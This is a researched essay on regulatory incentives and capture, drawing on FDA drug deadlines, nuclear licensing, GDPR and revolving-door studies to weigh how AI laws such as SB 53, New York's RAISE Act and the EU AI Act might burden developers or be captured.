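In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to finish 90 percent of its reviews within six months for drugs that promised a major improvement and within twelve months for the rest. Congress cut the twelve-month deadline to ten months in 1997. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Olson, in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, puts the increase in speed at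 50 percent.

A staff shortage, rather than fear of blame, probably caused some of the earlier delay. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of funding mattered much more than whether it came from taxpayers or companies. This counts against the common suspicion that the FDA sped up because the industry was paying it.

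The deadlines also created a new risk of embarrassment for officials. Investors, patient groups and financial analysts begin to pay attention as a deadline approaches, Carpenter explained in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). A late decision could also cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a drug had missed its deadline, officials had less reason to hurry.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tested whether deadlines affected decisions, using 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Approvals bunched around the deadline dates only after the deadlines were introduced in 1992. For the most urgent drugs, the chance of approval in any given month was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth.

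They then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs from the deadline period. Compared with other drugs, those that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 3.3 times the odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label. The FDA approved several dangerous drugs at the deadline, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, including Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

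The evidence is observational, and drugs that officials approve at the last minute could differ from the others in ways that make them riskier. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for such differences, including the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that Carpenter and colleagues had left out obvious confounding factors and that their data contained clear errors. Even if the link is real, it does not show that the deadlines were a mistake, because patients also benefited from getting good drugs earlier, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge.

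The speed of review also varies within the FDA. A 2014 report from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, found that the divisions for cancer drugs and antivirals worked about twice as fast as the average. They did not have more money or easier tasks, and the report found no loss of safety. AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to treatments, and cancer patients are also well organised. Both divisions may be faster because their delays are easier to see.

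### Nuclear licensing

Regulators of nuclear power have an even stronger incentive to be cautious. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress then broke it up and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC officials would face blame for an accident but could expect little credit for the electricity from a safe reactor. If a utility burns coal because it cannot build a reactor, nobody can identify the people who die from the pollution. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that closing reactors in Germany after 2011 caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from dirtier air.

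Fear of blame explains the NRC's slow reviews more plausibly than Niskanen's theory does. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, but Congress sets the agency's budget and the fees go to the Treasury to offset it, so longer reviews don't automatically give the agency more money to spend.

An executive order of May 2025 accused the NRC of protecting Americans from remote risks without considering the cost. It noted that only two of the reactors the agency had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the NRC licensed 14 reactors between 2012 and 2018 and companies completed only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Companies gave up on the other 12 mainly because of high construction costs, cheap natural gas and weak demand for electricity.

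Safety rules can raise construction costs too. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues studied decades of American reactor costs and found that safety requirements were an important cause of rising costs, but not the only one. Much of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, and from falling productivity on building sites.

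The NRC has also been too lenient. In 2001 its staff worried about cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the owner run the reactor until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay. Someone who assumed that regulators only try to avoid blame would not have predicted this decision.

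Congress tried to change the agency's incentives with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that safety regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. It also reduced hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors, from $318 to $148 under the fee schedule for 2025. The 2025 executive order called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish revising its rules. The month after the order, President Trump dismissed one of the agency's commissioners, which critics saw as an attack on its independence.

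Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 they had planned. It will be much harder to tell whether safety has suffered, because serious accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove little. The study of drug deadlines suggests looking for smaller problems in designs that officials approve just before a deadline.

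### An AI regulator with too little to do

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. An early version would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive the developers' safety certifications. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024), an essay by AI policy researcher Dean Ball in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses the proposed division to show how a regulator with a narrow purpose might gradually expand.

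Ball asks readers to imagine working at the new agency. If criminals use AI to attack a water plant, the FBI and the state attorney general will take over. If no such attacks occur, you have little to do except file paperwork. Meanwhile, parents start homeschooling their children with AI, and public schools lose pupils. The teachers' unions and their allies in the legislature ask whether the models are biased or follow the state curriculum. Your agency has no authority over schools, but it regulates the models, and the legislature controls its budget.

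You might therefore take another look at the safety certifications of the companies whose models are replacing teachers. You could send a stern letter, demand internal records or encourage a lawsuit. You could also use your power over fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. The bill applied to a new model only if it cost at least $100 million to train. For fine-tuned versions of such models, the bill at that time set only a computing threshold, which the agency could change. Ball saw nothing to stop the agency from lowering this threshold until it covered almost any model for education or legal services.

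| Step in the argument | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agency has little catastrophic risk to police | Conjectural | This depends on how dangerous models become, and testing them could keep staff busy even if no catastrophe occurs |
| Staff look for other ways to prove their worth | Partly supported | Regulators care about their reputations, but many officials do not want their agencies to grow |
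| Threatened professions press the agency to act | Supported for other regulators | Organised groups have influenced truck weight limits and the speed of drug reviews |
| The agency uses its safety powers to help them | Conjectural | It would risk its reputation for expertise, and a lawsuit would have to persuade a judge |
| The agency has the power to cover many more fine-tuned models | Supported | The version of the bill that Ball discussed gave it this power |
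| The agency uses that power against AI in schools or law | Conjectural | Nobody has observed an agency of this kind |
| Legislators reward it with more staff and authority | Conjectural | Legislatures do expand agencies, but often for other reasons, such as a scandal |

If the four conjectured steps were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of happening, the chance of all four happening would be only 24 percent. But Ball did not mean his argument to depend on schools. He expects AI to threaten doctors, lawyers and other influential groups over the next 10 to 20 years, and any of them might apply similar pressure. His general prediction is therefore more likely to come true than any one version of it.

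Ball describes something like the truck weight limits that Stigler studied, where railways used regulation to hold back a competitor. The AI industry would be the victim, so this is not capture by that industry. It also requires more than an agency that wants to grow. An agency with a strong reputation for technical judgement might refuse to get involved in a dispute about schools, because it would have more to lose.

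Legislators later changed the bill in ways that addressed such worries. They added a $10 million minimum cost for fine-tuned models and removed the Frontier Model Division in August 2024, giving some of its functions to other state bodies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, so there is no record of how the agency would have behaved.

A commenter on the essay shared Ball's concerns but feared that having no agency would be worse. If a teacher used AI to cover up a crime, or an interest group publicised a model's outrageous output, an existing agency might bend its rules a little to satisfy the public. Without an agency, politicians would have to show that they were doing something, and might pass a much broader law in a panic.

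The history of drug regulation supports only part of this reply. The thalidomide scandal helped lead Congress to pass a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs were effective, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous. Scandals can therefore lead to rules that go well beyond the original problem. But the FDA already existed and had kept thalidomide off the American market. Having a regulator did not prevent Congress from passing a broader law, and may have made it easier, because an agency was ready to receive the new powers.

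In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball argues that society has good reason to guard against catastrophic misuse of frontier AI, but he prefers competing private certifiers to a central government regulator. He also points out that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold that covers only the leading models today will eventually cover those of much smaller firms. A law can therefore come to cover more firms without any official trying to expand it. Preventing this requires giving someone the power to raise the threshold, but an official with that power may also be able to lower it.

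California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in 2026 (Koonin, 2026, *Regulating AI Development*), prevents the state's technology department from expanding its own authority. The department recommends changes to the definitions of the models and developers that the act covers, but only the legislature can make them. As a result, small firms may have to wait for legislators to act if the threshold in those definitions becomes outdated.

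## How compliance costs and permits can favour large firms

Incumbents can gain from a rule that costs them money if it costs their rivals more, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Whether a large AI developer would gain this way depends largely on how the cost varies with firm size.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) developed the idea for antitrust law. Courts already knew about predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out a rival and hopes to recover the money later. Raising a rival's costs is less risky because the firm does not have to lose money first. It also works if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs sells less, so the firm can immediately raise its price or gain market share.

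A firm can raise its rivals' costs without the government's help, for example by signing exclusive deals with shops. In one case that Salop and Scheffman cite, an industry-wide wage contract cost small firms more than large ones, because the large firms relied more on machinery. Regulation can have the same effect. A compulsory product standard might shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

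Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that cannot influence the price. The dominant firm gains if a rule raises the price it can charge, at its present output, by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Let c be the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, and s the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy d percent less and the small firms produce e percent more. The price then rises by approximately:

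c / (1 + d/(e × (1 − s)))

Suppose the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, the elasticity of demand (d) is 0.5 and the small firms' elasticity of supply (e) is 1. If a rule adds $9 to the small firms' cost per unit, the price rises by $4. The dominant firm therefore gains if the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost. If customers could easily do without the product, so that d was 2, the price would rise by only $1.50.

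### Who can afford $10 million a year?

Many compliance costs depend little on how much a firm sells. A company needs roughly the same legal advice and safety tests for a model with a million users as for one with a hundred million. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year, and that developers normally keep 8 percent of their revenue as profit. The rule would take all the profit of a developer with $125 million in revenue, but only 1 percent of the profit of a developer with $12.5 billion.

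| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Profit before the rule | $800 million | $8 million |
| Cost of the rule | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 10% |
| Profit after the rule | $790 million | loss of $2 million |

The small developer may have to close, but the large one is also worse off unless it wins enough new business. If it took over all of the small firm's sales at its usual profit margin, it would earn $8 million, less than the $10 million the rule costs it. If the rule closed five such firms and the large developer took over half of their sales, it would earn $20 million and come out $10 million ahead. Evidence that a rule hurts small firms more therefore doesn't establish that large firms benefit. An incumbent with only a few small competitors might reasonably oppose the rule, unless it expected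 one of them to become a serious threat.

Fixed costs also affect prices differently from the per-unit costs in Salop and Scheffman's formula. A firm that stays in business has no reason to charge more just because it has paid an auditor, so fixed costs affect prices mainly by driving firms out or discouraging new ones. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, and extend it to fixed ones.

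An exemption can reverse the effect. If the rule applies only to firms with revenue above $500 million, the small developer pays nothing and the large one is at a slight disadvantage. The burden is then heaviest for firms just above the threshold. A developer with revenue of $501 million would pay about 2 percent of it, twenty times the share that the largest firm pays. Its revenue would have to reach about $625 million for it to make as much profit as it did at $500 million, so it might put off expanding or sell itself to a larger company.

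Permits add the cost of waiting, which is harder on newcomers. An established developer can keep selling its existing models while officials review the next one. A newcomer that spends $5 million a month and waits six months for its first permit needs $30 million to cover the wait before it can sell anything. Its investors must also accept the risk that the permit never comes. Exempting small firms from licensing would solve this problem, but it would weaken the rule if a small firm could build a dangerous model.

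### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best-measured case in the technology industry is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. The GDPR requires companies to limit the personal data they process, and regulators can fine them up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue.

Websites rely on outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising, host videos and count visitors. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018. They visited the sites repeatedly through a connection that appeared to be in France. Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15 percent. Three-quarters of this drop came within a few days of the deadline.

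Sites tended to keep the largest vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms would score 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000. The index rose 17 percent for all vendors together, from 146 to 171, and 25 percent for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time.

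The websites chose which vendors to drop, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they may have preferred large vendors because these had better products or seemed legally safer. Fixed compliance costs may therefore not have caused the shift toward large vendors. Similarly, a hospital worried about liability might choose a famous AI developer over an unknown one. An exemption for small developers would then not help them much, because their customers would still have to comply.

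By the end of 2018, concentration had returned to its earlier level overall, although it was still 6.3 percent higher in advertising. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed once they saw no enforcement. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no good control group because the law affected websites around the world. Their first-week figures are therefore more reliable than their year-end ones. They also had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether Google used its larger share to charge more.

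*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found much larger effects among phone apps. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number of available apps fell by about a third in a year, and the entry rate of new apps fell by 47 percent. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the app market to estimate that, in the long run, consumers would lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps.

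Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the missing apps. In 2018 the company began purging outdated apps, which had piled up for ten years. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store, which had always removed old ones, barely changed that spring. Downloads from Google's store rose by about 16 percent between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018.

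Janßen and colleagues had two other pieces of evidence that the GDPR caused the exits, but neither rules out Google's purge of apps as the cause. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. And 42 percent of apps from EU developers left within a year, compared with 38 to 50 percent of those from six other countries. These similar rates could mean that the law affected developers everywhere, or that something else did.

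The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to other causes, because it was about as large in Apple's store as in Google's. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR therefore probably discouraged new apps, even if it caused far fewer than a million to disappear.

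Neither study put a value on privacy. Sharing data with fewer vendors was one of the law's aims, so the 15 percent fall that raised concerns about competition was partly a success. Apps also became less intrusive, although that trend had already begun. The estimated 32 percent loss to consumers comes from having fewer apps to choose from and does not include any benefit from apps collecting less data. The app study also does not show that established developers profited. Its model predicts that total app use, and therefore revenue, would fall by 31 percent.

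### Which AI developers have to comply

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review.

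The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and the results of their risk assessments. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

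Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The amended act closely follows California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two with a newer Illinois law. All three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and none is a licensing law.

The EU AI Act has a lower computing threshold and no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of the training data.

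| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for the heavier duties | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

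Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* is the source for the California deadlines and fines. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at California's revenue threshold, and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion in revenue. The maximum European fine for the larger company would be $300 million.

There are few reliable estimates of what these duties cost a frontier developer. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by Andrea Renda, looked at different duties, which apply to much smaller firms. It estimated that a quality management system for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain, which could be a serious burden for a company with ten employees.

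Writing California's transparency report would add little to the cost of training a frontier model. An Nvidia H100 chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 69 million hours to reach 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, the training run would cost about $140 million. If the report kept two people busy for a year at $300,000 each, it would add less than half a percent, so any company able to pay for the training could also pay for the report. The European duties are more likely to affect a small company, because a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost only about $14 million.

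SB 53 gives incumbents another advantage. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the act relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the act passed, so they had less new work to do than a company starting from nothing. This resembles Salop and Scheffman's product standard, except that a newcomer can read the incumbents' frameworks and copy the useful parts.

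Before passing the bill, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million (California State Assembly, 2025). Dropping the audits saved the largest developers money, and raising the threshold helped medium-sized ones. California may yet require more than disclosure. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Mandatory standards could cost developers far more than publishing a report, and compliance costs would then be larger relative to training costs.

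### Why licensing is harder on open-weight developers

Open-weight developers, who let anyone download and run their models, can comply with most disclosure rules as easily as other companies. They can describe a model and publish test results before releasing it. Licensing rules are harder for them to meet if they must keep control of the model after its release.

Suppose a licence requires the developer to block requests for help with biological weapons and to withdraw the model if a serious problem emerges. A company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor users, improve its filters and switch the model off. An open-weight developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Ball points out that the developer often cannot monitor how people use the model either, and that malicious users can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. A larger compliance budget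 would not solve these problems, so the licence could amount to a ban on releasing the weights.

Duties that cover what other people do with a model raise a similar difficulty. An early version of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have required a senior officer to sign the company's yearly safety certification under penalty of perjury. It would also have required developers to report safety incidents that affected modified versions of their models. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can keep a list of these versions, but if 5,000 people download a model and modify it on their own computers, its developer may not know who any of them are.

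Some open-weight developers, such as Meta and Alibaba, are very large, so a burden on open-weight developers does not always fall on small firms. But many small firms build products on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. If a licensing law stopped new open-weight releases, these firms would have to pay for access to closed models, and the companies selling that access would no longer compete with new free models.

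The heavier burden may still be justified, because a developer that cannot control its model also cannot stop people from misusing it. In 2025 Ball thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change. Someone who believes it has changed could support the same licence that a closed developer wants for commercial reasons.

### Thresholds that go out of date

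A fixed computing threshold can become both too strict and too lenient. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls the problem Ball raised "scope creep", because smaller firms cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing fell by 90 percent, the $140 million training run would cost $14 million. SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt a small company from the heavier duties, but not from the others.

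Better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. In 2025, Ball estimated that efficiency was improving by about 400 percent a year. At that rate, matching a model built with 10²⁶ operations would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations a year later and 4 × 10²⁴ after two years, which is below even the European threshold.

This has already affected leading models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A colleague clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another participant noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

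If even one Claude model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to maintain a safety framework. But the act requires a report at release only for frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for a Claude model below the threshold. A newcomer that matched the leading models using fewer than 10²⁶ operations could avoid the act altogether. The threshold would then favour the newcomer over the incumbent, but the public would know less about a model that might be just as dangerous.

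*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the earlier example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly used too little computing for SB 1047 to have covered it. Models like this get better results by spending longer on each question, and a threshold based on training does not include the computing used to answer questions.

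Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that everyone would measure training compute the same way. A developer might restart a failed run from an earlier point, or use one model to generate training data for another, and a law has to specify whether that computing counts. If states gave different answers, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Developers would have reason to choose whichever method kept them below it, and regulators might respond with expensive audits. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer that laws cover companies based on their total spending on AI research or computing.

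An agency with the power to adjust a threshold could respond faster than a legislature, but it would also decide which firms have to pay for compliance. If compliance costs $10 million a year, raising the threshold slightly to exempt a developer just above it would save that developer the full amount. The developer would have good reason to lobby for the change, and its competitors might lobby against it.

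The EU accepted this risk by letting the European Commission change the computing threshold and decide that a particular model below it poses systemic risk. An earlier version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general a similar power over which developers the act covered, but legislators removed it, so the state's technology department can now only recommend changes.

The California Department of Technology must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model or developer is covered. Outsiders would struggle to do this now, since Kaplan says public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

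## How officials come to depend on industry for information and staff

California's technology department has to advise on a computing threshold, but only the developers know for certain how much computing they used. Many regulators similarly rely on companies for information, recruits and sometimes inspectors, so a company may get favourable treatment without paying anyone for it.

### What an agency can keep from its overseers

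Stigler treated the state as a single seller of regulation. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991) divided it into Congress and an agency. In their model, the regulated firm knows how good its technology is. The agency investigates and sometimes finds out, while Congress lacks the time and expertise to investigate and relies on the agency's report. The agency cannot fake evidence, but it can hide what it has found by reporting that it found nothing.

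Suppose the government needs a project that only one company can carry out. Before any savings, the project costs $90 million if the company's technology is good and $100 million if it is poor. The company's managers can save $10 million with effort they value at $2.5 million, or $20 million with effort they value at $10 million. Congress sees the final bill but not the technology or the effort.

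Congress might offer to pay an $80 million bill plus a $10 million bonus, just enough to persuade a company with poor technology to save $20 million. A company with good technology can reach $80 million by saving only $10 million, so it collects the same bonus for much less effort and earns a rent of $7.5 million. If the agency proved that the technology was good, Congress could insist on a $70 million bill for the same bonus, and the rent would disappear. The company would therefore spend up to $7.5 million to stop the agency from revealing this.

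A company can reward officials for staying quiet without giving them cash. Laffont and Tirole mention future jobs, friendly relations and not criticising the agency in public. Such favours usually cost the company more than they are worth to officials. If the company would spend up to $7.5 million to stop officials from revealing that its technology is good, and every $1 of benefit to them costs it $1.50, they can gain at most $5 million. Congress can keep them honest by giving the agency an extra $5 million whenever it proves that the technology is good.

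Congress can also make the secret less valuable. If it asks for savings of only $12 million when it does not know the technology, the rent falls to $3.5 million and the necessary reward to about $2.3 million. But if the technology is poor, the government loses $8 million in savings. The threat of capture thus makes the contract worse even though no favours have been done. Laffont and Tirole suspect that visible favours are only "the tip of the iceberg", and that most of the cost comes from rules designed to prevent favours.

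The model also implies that a group can gain from influencing officials only if it benefits when Congress is ignorant, because officials can only withhold information. Suppose a polluting factory produces less when Congress is unsure of its costs. Local residents who want less pollution then benefit from the agency's silence, as the factory does, so the two groups' pressures add up instead of cancelling out. Customers who want more of the product would rather Congress knew the truth, so they have no reason to try to influence the agency. This result depends on the factory being essential. If Congress can close it, stronger pressure from residents may hurt the owner.

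Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress itself serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification, and they offer no data. Their model is still useful for thinking about safety tests. When an agency reports that it found no dangerous abilities in an AI model, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the model is safe, the tests were poor or the agency withheld what it found.

### Too much to read

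Officials can also receive more information than they can use. American agencies usually publish a draft rule and invite comments, and the law requires them to consider everything people send. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that this favors whoever can afford to send the most, a result she calls "information capture".

Wagner writes that a participant in rulemaking doesn't have to persuade its opponents if it can wear them down. Suppose three companies each submit 1,000 pages of technical analysis, and a specialist can check 50 pages a day. An agency with ten specialists needs six working days to check it all. A charity with one specialist needs about three months, so it will probably give up, and the agency will hear detailed objections from only one side. Follow-up letters, meetings and petitions to reconsider the final rule add to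 the burden.

This can happen even to officials who are determined to resist pressure, and even when companies do not intend to overwhelm them. Without that intent, it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires deliberate action by the industry, although the effect on the rule could be the same. Wagner's main examples are pollution and toxic chemicals, where rules are technical and the people they protect are scattered.

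In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept the 2,664 that were long enough to analyse and not part of a mass campaign. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and compared different kinds of commenter.

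| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 times |

Businesses cited mostly websites, while trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited more laws and government documents. Tran and colleagues found that more than half of the commenters they could check for self-citation had cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities.

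Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their study is good evidence that businesses do not dominate the published research that reaches regulators through comments. It is a weaker test of Wagner's theory, because they compared comments of equal length, while she is concerned about the total amount officials have to read. They also left out attached reports, which might make up much of that total. And a company could give officials valuable information without citing anything, for example by describing unpublished tests of its own model.

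They also could not measure whether the evidence changed any decisions, since many of the proposals have not led to a rule. The earlier research they review is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. He thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court.

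### When officials see things as the industry does

In 1992 a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was in the courts, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. Under that rule, Citibank's late fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business for the state's favourable rules. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

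Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes two decades of decisions in which American financial regulators gave banks much of what they wanted. Bribery explains this poorly, and he doubts that hopes of a well-paid job explain all of it. He suggests that many officials sincerely came to believe that deregulation was good for the public.

Kwak calls this "cultural capture", and ProMarket lists the three ways he thinks it works. Regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. An official who is unsure whether a new kind of security is dangerous might trust a banker who studied at the same university, without realizing that their shared background affected the decision. The effect is likely to be strongest when the evidence is unclear, because trust can then have more influence.

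Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak notes that the financial crisis of 2007–2008 does not by itself show that the earlier decisions were wrong, since a reasonable gamble can turn out badly. Economists had plausible arguments that deregulation would make credit cheaper. He concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes, and that good data on officials' social lives are hard to find. An official who is persuaded by bankers' arguments will write the same rule as one who agrees because the bankers are impressive. Researchers would need to compare officials who faced similar decisions but had different ties to the industry to tell the two apart.

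### Patent examiners and their future employers

In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the industry it regulates, at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners there decide whether inventions deserve a patent. Many later join the private firms that file applications for inventors, so an examiner may spend years ruling on applications from a future employer.

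The patent office is a good place to study this because each examiner makes many similar decisions about many different firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how examiners treated the firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms, and with how their colleagues treated the same firms. An examiner who was lenient with everyone or a firm that always filed strong applications would therefore not distort the results.

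In one study, patent examiners granted roughly 10 to 20 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. If an examiner normally approved 60 of 100 applications, this would mean 66 to 72 for the future employer. Examiners showed much of the same leniency to other firms that might have hired them, and they were most lenient in years when firms were recruiting. The additional patents seemed to be of lower quality, since later inventors cited them less. This counts against the innocent explanation that examiners go to work for firms whose applications they admire.

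Other economists have suggested that the revolving door could make regulators tougher. A law firm that defends companies against the government wants to hire someone who knows how the government wins. A young official might therefore work hard on difficult cases to show their skill, and might prefer complicated rules because they make expertise more valuable.

In 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues studied the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. On the whole, the results fit the theory that lawyers pursue cases aggressively to improve their job prospects. Similarly, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that more bank regulators left for the private sector in periods of strict enforcement, when their knowledge was presumably worth more.

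These findings are compatible. A firm that files patents gains directly from a lenient examiner, and few people will ever look at the examiner's decision. A government lawyer's opponents, however, can see how well the lawyer performs, and a reputation for losing would hurt the lawyer's chances of being hired. Whether an AI tester is more like the examiner or the lawyer may depend on how much of the tester's work other experts can see. Leniency is easy to hide if the only visible result is that a model passed.

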